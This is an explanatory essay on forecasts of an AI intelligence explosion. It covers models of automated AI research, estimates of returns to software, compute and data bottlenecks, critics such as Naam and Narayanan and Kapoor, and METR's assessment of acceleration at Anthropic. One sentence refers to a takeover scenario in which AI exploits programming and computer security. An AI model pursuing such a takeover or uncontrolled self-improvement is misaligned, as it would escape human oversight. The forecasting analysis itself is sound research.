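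Partial automation raises output because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research project, the same staff can put twice as much work into each of the others, which doubles the project's output. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more work on its own tasks than people did, which partly makes up for the limited human work on the others. Davidson guesses that this could raise the multiple to as much as 1/(1 − x)³.

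| Share of tasks AI automates | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

These figures support Christiano's expectation of a ramp, since AI speeds up research substantially well before it can do all the work. The increase also steepens towards the end, as going from 50% to 75% of the work adds more speed than going from nothing to 50%.

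Davidson then ran the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, and 80% of runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is shorter than the takeoff in his best-guess scenario partly because in some runs AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In those runs, AI has already sped up its own development considerably by the time it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks.

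He fitted an r of about 1.25 for software, measuring research effort by spending. He also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double only every two and a half years at first, although most measurements at the time suggested one to two years. He called this conservative and said that a faster rate would shorten takeoff. In later work he assumes a doubling time of six months, so the slower rate probably makes his 2023 takeoff estimates too long.

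### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Davidson focus only on the software feedback in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration driven by better AI software, without more or better chips.

They illustrate the condition with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Each time its efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AIs. The first doubling takes two papers, and so two months. If the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they instead take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and just over one month. If that pattern continued, all further doublings would finish within eight months of the start. Ideas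 get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of AIs.

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing past improvements in software with past growth in research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than research inputs, the returns seem strong enough for an explosion. Eth and Davidson collect several such estimates, most from Epoch.

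| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider computer vision the most relevant of these, but even its estimate runs from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson warn that the assumptions behind this calculation are questionable.

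Eth and Davidson raise their estimate of r for AI as a whole for two reasons. Techniques such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks) multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and new abilities are worth more than lower costs. They suggest that each of these could increase r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

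All these estimates come from periods when researchers also had more computing power every year, so some of the progress may be due to extra experiments rather than extra researchers. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson lower their range to 0.5–2 for a world with fixed compute. The adjustment is a judgement, but it changes their conclusion from progress probably accelerating to progress that may or may not accelerate.

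They also compare different values of r, assuming the first doubling takes one month. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. With an r of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the same gain takes about 73 days.

These examples ignore crowding, which makes a large difference. Since λ − β equals λ × (1 − 1/r), a low λ brings growth closer to a plain exponential whatever r is. If λ is 0.3, the thirtyfold gain takes about six months with an r of 0.7 and just under four with an r of 3. With crowding, then, a fizzle takes about 1.6 times as long as a strong explosion, compared with four times as long without it, at least over the first thirtyfold gain.

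### How large an explosion?

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden add an initial speed-up and a ceiling to the standard equation. Their simulation starts when a company has fully automated its AI research, and it holds the company's compute fixed from then on. They assume that the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which increases its research labour 900-fold.

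Davidson and Houlden expect a much smaller increase in the speed of software progress, because researchers get in one another's way and experiments use scarce computing power. Five AI researchers they cite implied a tenfold speed-up when asked about the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic model gives a 15-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easier improvements.

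They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. To get the median, they start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to account for new abilities, then raise it to about 4 for fine-tuning and similar methods. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for easy discoveries at ever larger scales of hardware. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030. The median is close to the original estimate only because the large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel.

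The ceiling is even harder to estimate. They put a person's lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations, the same figure as the low biological anchor, and guess that training the first AI able to automate AI research might take around 10²⁸. On these figures, AI could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They think the best possible software would be far more efficient still, because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and biology restricts how brains can learn. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system.

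In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 one sixth of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress would therefore speed up for slightly less than two orders of magnitude and then slow down. In the median case, the explosion ends early, which neither Good's argument nor the plain equation would suggest.

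Davidson and Houlden express their results in years of total AI progress at the 2020–2024 rate. They attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute. Since compute is fixed in the simulation, three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
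| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress is the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced at the end of 2024. If three more years of progress happened in one year, they would start from AI that already matched human researchers.

The one-year figures depend little on whether progress accelerates. If software kept improving at its initial faster rate, a sixfold speed-up would be enough for three years of progress in one year, and a twentyfold speed-up for ten. Under Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up, the chances of these are 60% and 17%, almost the same as in the full model, where acceleration in some simulations and slowing in others roughly cancel out. The four-month figures depend more on acceleration. Without it, the chance of three years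 of progress in four months would fall from about 40% to 21%, and ten years of progress would be impossible.

The initial speed-up is therefore the first input to question in the 60% estimate. It is based on a handful of interviews, a simple formula and the forecasters' judgement. Davidson and Houlden say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They are more confident in the rougher conclusion that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and might be more than ten times as fast. They rule out thirty times unless researchers discover a very different kind of AI.

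The model also covers only the later part of the final stage, after AI has taken over all of the research. In one variant, Davidson and Houlden let the speed-up build gradually over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year stays at about 60%, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30%. They attribute the increase to the higher r and more distant ceiling they used in this variant, so it doesn't show that a gradual start makes the later explosion stronger.

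### Loops through chips and the economy

Even if r for software is below 1, AI progress could still accelerate through other routes. AI can help design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. It can also raise economic output, part of which pays for more research. This second loop has the same structure as Kremer's model, with chips in place of people.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't change this result if automation spreads quickly enough.

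Automating just 5% of chip research could be enough to make growth accelerate. If r is 0.8 for software, doubling AI labour produces 0.8 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and the software loop alone would die out. If AI also does 5% of chip research, doubling AI labour raises total research effort on chips by 0.05 doublings. Eth and Davidson report an r of about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, so this adds 0.25 doublings of computing power. Together, the two loops produce 1.05 doublings of AI labour for each initial doubling, so growth accelerates.

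This example leaves out the time needed to manufacture and install new chips. A feedback loop that depends on chip production can make an explosion possible, but the explosion may not be quick. The example's six years are also much longer than the periods in Davidson and Houlden's table. Whether world output would first double over four years, as Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires, depends on how late in those six years output growth speeds up.

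### Growth without a date for infinity

In the standard equation, any growth that keeps accelerating becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Few if any forecasters expect this literally. Forecasters generally treat the curve as a good description for some time before that date, much as biologists use exponential growth to describe a population that still has plenty of food. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that whether accelerating growth becomes infinite on a definite date depends on the form of the equation.

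Ord replaces A^(1+λ−β) with an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). Raising A by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date of infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A becomes infinite at t* if and only if the sum is finite. The sum is finite for A² but infinite for A log A, so in the second case A never becomes infinite, even though its growth rate, log A, keeps rising.

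If dA/dt = A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A goes from 10 to 100 in one period, it reaches 10,000 after a second period of the same length and 100 million after a third. Ordinary exponential growth would have reached only 10,000 after the third. A eventually overtakes any exponential, but it remains finite at every date.

Ord gives an example of how such growth could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they benefit slightly from one another's work. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. He admits that this case is narrow, and that growth could easily follow a different pattern if researchers crowded one another or ideas became harder to find. In the standard kind of model, this case would have little importance.

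AI improves in steps. A company trains a model, uses it for research, and builds the findings into the next one. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time, a term physicists also use for nuclear chain reactions. If each generation takes six months, only two fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount to the level of AI capability, A, so A cannot become infinite by any date, however large the gains are. For example, the continuous rule dA/dt = A² reaches infinity in finite time, but its stepped version, Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ², grows roughly like dA/dt = A log A, which stays finite.

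Infinite growth in a finite time requires infinitely many generations in that time. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, they all fit into a year. A then becomes infinite within the year even if each generation adds only one unit. But if the second generation takes a half of six months, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, and A never becomes infinite, however much each generation adds. Ord's theorem therefore requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that A grows without limit.

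In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a feedback loop in which AI designs the computers it runs on. If the AI thinks twice as fast each time computer speed doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, computer speed would become infinite after four years. In reality, each new kind of chip takes some minimum time to design and make, so the doublings could not keep getting shorter indefinitely.

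Ord thinks it is very unlikely that developers could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. If generation time has a floor and each generation improves AI by a constant percentage, he expects progress to start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its floor, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, and it would level off as AI approaches whatever limit applies.

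Ord's result also makes early evidence harder to interpret. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. Under the standard equation, such acceleration would imply that the measure becomes infinite by a particular date, but if monthly growth simply kept rising by 10 percentage points, the measure would stay finite forever. More generally, he shows that no measurement over a limited range can establish whether growth will become infinite, because that always depends on what happens outside the range. An r above 1 over the observed range is some evidence for an explosion, but little evidence of how far it would go.

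### How long training takes

Training is the most obvious source of a minimum generation time. When Eth and Davidson wrote in 2025, the initial training of the most powerful models took several months in large data centres. In their example with an r of 3 and a first doubling of one month, the continuous curve reaches infinity after about 81 days. If each new model took two months to train, a company would still be training its second one at that point. So progress could not follow the curve that quickly unless companies trained models much faster or improved them without full retraining.

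Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could improve prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or divide up a task. Ord agrees that some of these loops of improvement take only seconds. But he expects their gains to run out quickly because they change a small part of what makes an AI good at research; new scaffolding, for example, leaves the model itself unchanged.

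Companies can also use better algorithms to shorten training. If efficiency rises 30-fold, a company could cut the length of its next training run to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden tested this in another variant of their model. They estimate that in a typical explosion the pace of progress doubles after every five doublings of software. Using one extra doubling to shorten training raises the number needed to six. The chances of fitting three or ten years of progress into one year change by no more than about two percentage points.

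Retraining therefore seems to be a minor obstacle as long as training can keep getting shorter. Davidson and Houlden's variant sets no minimum training time, though, and a minimum could matter a great deal. Suppose each generation makes AI three times better. Once generations reach a two-month minimum, AI improves about 700-fold in a year. With a one-month minimum, it improves about 500,000-fold. Growth is exponential in both cases and doesn't reach infinity at a finite date, but the length of the final stage would differ greatly.

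Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a related limit. He compares how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes further progress. The ratio, R, plays a similar role to the multiplication factor k in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. If R is above 1, the effects of the improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. They can never multiply by more than R per cycle, though more computing power or more researchers can bring growth closer to that maximum. With an R of 1.5, the effects could at most roughly double in a year of six-month cycles, or grow about 130-fold in a year of monthly cycles.

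Burtsev's R does not depend on how fast people are already making progress. Progress can be rapid while R is below 1 if the budget is large, and it can look ordinary for a while after R passes 1. Rapid gains on benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that AI has started to drive its own improvement. Burtsev would look instead at how strongly each improvement feeds back into research, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how long a development cycle takes.

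The final stage could still be short even if generation time has a minimum. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, developers would make a decade of progress every year. To judge how close the leading companies are to such speeds, he suggests requiring them to report their current generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

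## What could stop the feedback

In the standard equation, AI progress accelerates whenever r is above 1 and AI does all the research. But besides research labour, developers need computing power to test ideas and train models, data to train them on, and people to do whatever AI cannot yet do. If AI labour multiplies while one of these inputs stays scarce, that input may limit the rate of progress. Ord shows that the time each round of improvement takes may also limit it.

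### Computing power for experiments

Labour and experiment compute are substitutes if a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, and complements if more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. Both are plausible. Extra researchers could screen ideas before testing them and learn more from each experiment. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large training run, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

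Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. In the table, a company keeps its experiment compute fixed while AI multiplies its research labour. Each figure is the company's research effort as a multiple of the original, assuming labour and compute matter equally at the start.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
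|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

With a σ of 0.5, research effort can at most double, so the feedback stops almost at once. With a σ of 0.8, effort is still capped, but at sixteen times its original level, and a speed-up that large could shorten the final stage a great deal.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, give a σ of 2.58.

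Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that researchers need larger experiments as models grow. They counted how many training runs of nearly full size a company's research compute could support. The cost of such a run rose faster than wages, yet companies kept shifting their spending towards compute. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

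If σ is below 1, an indefinite explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio one news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-full-size experiments the same for every company in every year, so we can learn little from the −0.10 about what happens when that number changes. The 2.58 fell to 0.89, just on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. In the table's example, though, a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling at roughly 300 times the original effort.

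If σ is exactly 1 and compute is fixed, r must be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2026) puts r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. Assuming σ is 1, dividing these figures by three reduces them to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress driven by software alone would then slow down. Eth and Davidson made a smaller correction for the same problem, halving their range for r.

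Experiments could settle more of this than further statistics on past spending:

- A company could randomly give some researchers larger compute budgets than others and compare what they discover. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ.
- Researchers could vary the training data while keeping the algorithm fixed, and the other way round, to find out how much of the progress comes from each.
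- They could test whether methods that win in small training runs also win in large ones. If small tests are reliable, experiment compute is much less scarce.

Only a few companies can afford the third experiment at full scale. Its result would matter because small tests are the most obvious way around the limit. If a run a thousandth of the full size shows how well an idea will work, a company can do a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size run. A fixed saving is a one-time gain, but AI researchers that kept getting better at predicting from small runs would keep loosening the limit. Sherburn found that the best model needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert, which suggests that skill can replace some experiments.

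Forecasters who expect a short takeoff often assume that experiment compute is scarce. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter points out that *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model both make this assumption. In both, scarce compute reduces the speed-up from automated research but does not eliminate it.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Developers also need compute for the final training run, and some improvements help far more in large runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than half, and all of them together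 reduced it less than tenfold.

The gain from switching to the transformer, by contrast, grew with scale. Compared with the LSTM, the design it replaced, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this gain to 352-fold at about 10²² operations, a typical training run in 2023 on the trend among notable models. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by training on more data relative to the size of the model. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct. In small training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved over a decade.

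Much of the progress attributed to a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have come from companies scaling up a few old ones. If so, estimates of r credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and those gains would stop if training compute stayed fixed. Ideas that help only at large scale would also be harder to find, because they show little benefit in small tests.

The evidence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, calls extrapolating to full-sized models heroic, since they are about five orders of magnitude larger. The experiments also leave out the later stages of training, which have become much more important since 2023.

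Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such ideas make an explosion less likely, but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. An example from Gundlach and colleagues shows why the interval matters. If a company trains ever larger models with one recent design, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all against a slightly older transformer. A company that compares each new method with last quarter's, at nearly the same compute, would therefore not mistake gains from scaling for gains from new methods. This defends companies' internal figures well, but most of those are secret. Published estimates of r still have the problem, because they generally cover many years.

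Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since given some of the missing information. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he states that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Larger training runs therefore explain less of the recent progress than outsiders thought, so fixed training compute looks like a weaker obstacle.

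Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His two statements are consistent if companies use most of their chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs. So Kaplan's account weakens the argument based on training compute more than the one based on experiment compute.

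### Better data

The designs of language models have changed surprisingly little. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software had improved tenfold a year, Ho's best guess for the current rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Ho finds it hard to attribute so large a gain to the modest differences between their designs and thinks better data explains much of it.

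In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that few purely algorithmic improvements have had a massive impact, and that better data has had a far larger effect than most other improvements. Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages. They now select and rewrite text, use models to generate more of it, and build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

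Patel and Han reach a similar conclusion in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), after training small models. They warn that better data may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to spare for bad text.

Whether a shortage of data would stop the feedback depends on where the data has to come from. AI systems doing research could write practice tasks and check the answers themselves, at least in programming and mathematics. Ho suggests that better practice tasks alone might be enough for an explosion. But if models need records of how people negotiate contracts or run hospitals, someone has to collect them, and faster thinking would help less.

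One way to get better data is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and used 3% of the compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without adding new ones.

A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter doubts that data could drive an explosion. The commenter argues that by the time AI can automate AI research, companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on practice tasks, so they will already have made the easy gains. This is a reasonable argument for lower returns, but it depends on automated researchers not finding kinds of data that people have missed.

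Epoch AI's essay gives reasons why r could be higher or lower than earlier estimates. Those estimates assumed that software improved threefold a year. At tenfold a year, software doubles about twice as often, which would make r about twice as large. The dependence on larger training runs would make r smaller. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15% chance that software becomes 100,000 times more efficient within one year, which would normally take five years at his tenfold rate.

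### Tasks that AI does not automate

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, nine for programming and analysis and one for deciding what to try. If AI does the programming and analysis a hundred times as fast, the project takes just under eight days, about a ninefold speed-up. Making the AI a million times faster would raise this only to tenfold, because the work people still have to do limits the overall speed-up.

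The feedback can continue if the human share of the work keeps shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this with a parameter for how quickly better AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the strictest case, where no task can make up for another, research effort can double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles if the human-only share also halves each time. This matches the growth in research effort under full automation. If the share falls by only about 30% per doubling, r must be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

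*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. The human share of the work could vanish within a few model generations if people mainly write the difficult code. But if they mainly judge which research directions are worth years of work, AI may improve more slowly at that task, because a company gets few chances to check such judgements.

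### Growth spurts

AI will probably speed up some parts of model development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a "growth spurt", an acceleration that sustains itself for a while and then ends.

Suppose developers need two processes to train a model, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. The total can never fall below 50, so all progress after the first tenfold gain can save at most 5 more units.

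A spurt can also end because a process approaches a natural limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes more. Rapid early gains could therefore be a poor guide to later progress. A temporary spurt might still matter a great deal for the final stage. If AI could improve processes that account for 90% of the cost, efficiency could rise almost tenfold before the remaining 10% limited further gains, and the resulting model might be able to automate that part too.

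### Narrow and broad capability

The feedback requires only that AI be good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which contributes to better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. In their model, only narrow capability feeds back into research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the economy hardly changed.

Broad capability would accelerate along with research if every doubling of algorithmic efficiency added the same amount to it, but later doublings might add less. Suppose efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third, while each doubling adds 10 points to broad capability in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. Broad capability then rises by 10 points in the first year, 10 in the second and 7.5 in the third, even though research accelerates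 throughout.

This could happen if AI overtakes people at well-defined optimisation problems but lacks the data to do so elsewhere. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) likewise argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Automated researchers that optimise for test scores might produce successors that excel mainly at tests.

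Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. Easily checked tasks include much of programming and mathematics, so even a narrow acceleration would have economic effects, and skills learned there may spread to other work. Reinforcement learning has already produced large gains on general measures. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training. Their combined capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. But a combined score does not show how much of the gain reached tasks that are hard to check.

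An acceleration confined to a few fields could also be dangerous without having a large economic effect. Christiano's takeover scenario depends heavily on programming and computer security, where an AI can usually tell whether an attempt has worked.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, brings several of these limits together. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve incredibly quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, but sees no evidence for a sudden jump to superintelligence soon. His main arguments, which Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises, are these:

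- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.
- Each gain in AI capability speeds up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress requires exponentially more compute and money.
- AI progress shows no sign of accelerating yet.

The first argument is about what AI can do now, so it will weaken if AI becomes able to handle longer pieces of work. The second and third are more central because they concern the strength of the feedback itself. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. But rising costs alone don't show that the feedback will die out, because ideas can get harder to find even when r is well above 1.

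The fourth argument has become less plausible. In November 2026, Cotra and Denain reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of an acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

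Naam's figure of five to ten is also sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model he uses, find that the feedback falls short of the threshold by less than a factor of two. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, adds that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel may achieve less than many people expect. He expects heavy crowding, which is a low λ in the standard equation. Parallel work succeeded in mathematics, where OpenAI could give its model thousands of separate problems, but AI research is harder to divide when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

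In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects more generally that the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". This is a fair criticism of Good's original argument, which never established that improvements would keep pace with the growing difficulty of making them. It is a reason to withhold belief in an explosion, but not a positive reason to expect a fizzle.

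### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical mainly about what happens outside the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around them. Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

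There is strong evidence that past technologies were adopted slowly. The usual reply is that sufficiently capable AI could do much of the adapting itself, for example by redesigning a company's procedures or operating the software its staff already use. This reply is more convincing for office work than for factories and hospitals, where someone has to install equipment or obtain a licence.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that AI will soon speed up its own development dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Limits on compute, data and automation affect whether AI can keep speeding up its own development. The gap between narrow and broad capability affects whether this produces superintelligence in every field.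 Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is mainly about the third claim, so someone could accept all of it and still expect AI research to accelerate sharply within a year.

Adoption nevertheless affects the length of the final stage, which ends only when AI has changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If businesses take fifteen years to reorganise, the final stage lasts at least that long, even if superintelligence arrives after two. The exception would be an AI of the kind Yudkowsky and Christiano fear, powerful enough to act without waiting for businesses and governments to adopt it.

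Slow adoption can also weaken the feedback, because AI companies pay for chips partly with what they earn from customers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can operate within a single company, long before AI affects the growth of the whole economy. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so a shortage of customers has not slowed the feedback much so far.

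## What has been measured, and what would count for or against each view

Researchers have begun to measure how strongly AI feeds back into AI research, but most of the data they need belong to AI companies. On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed study so far, an assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, although METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.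 METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

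The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of analysing the scores. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, and METR has two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case combining all developers' models is a poor way to measure Anthropic's progress.

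The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that explanation hard to maintain. This matters for the final stage because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, while a faster pace shortens the time between milestones.

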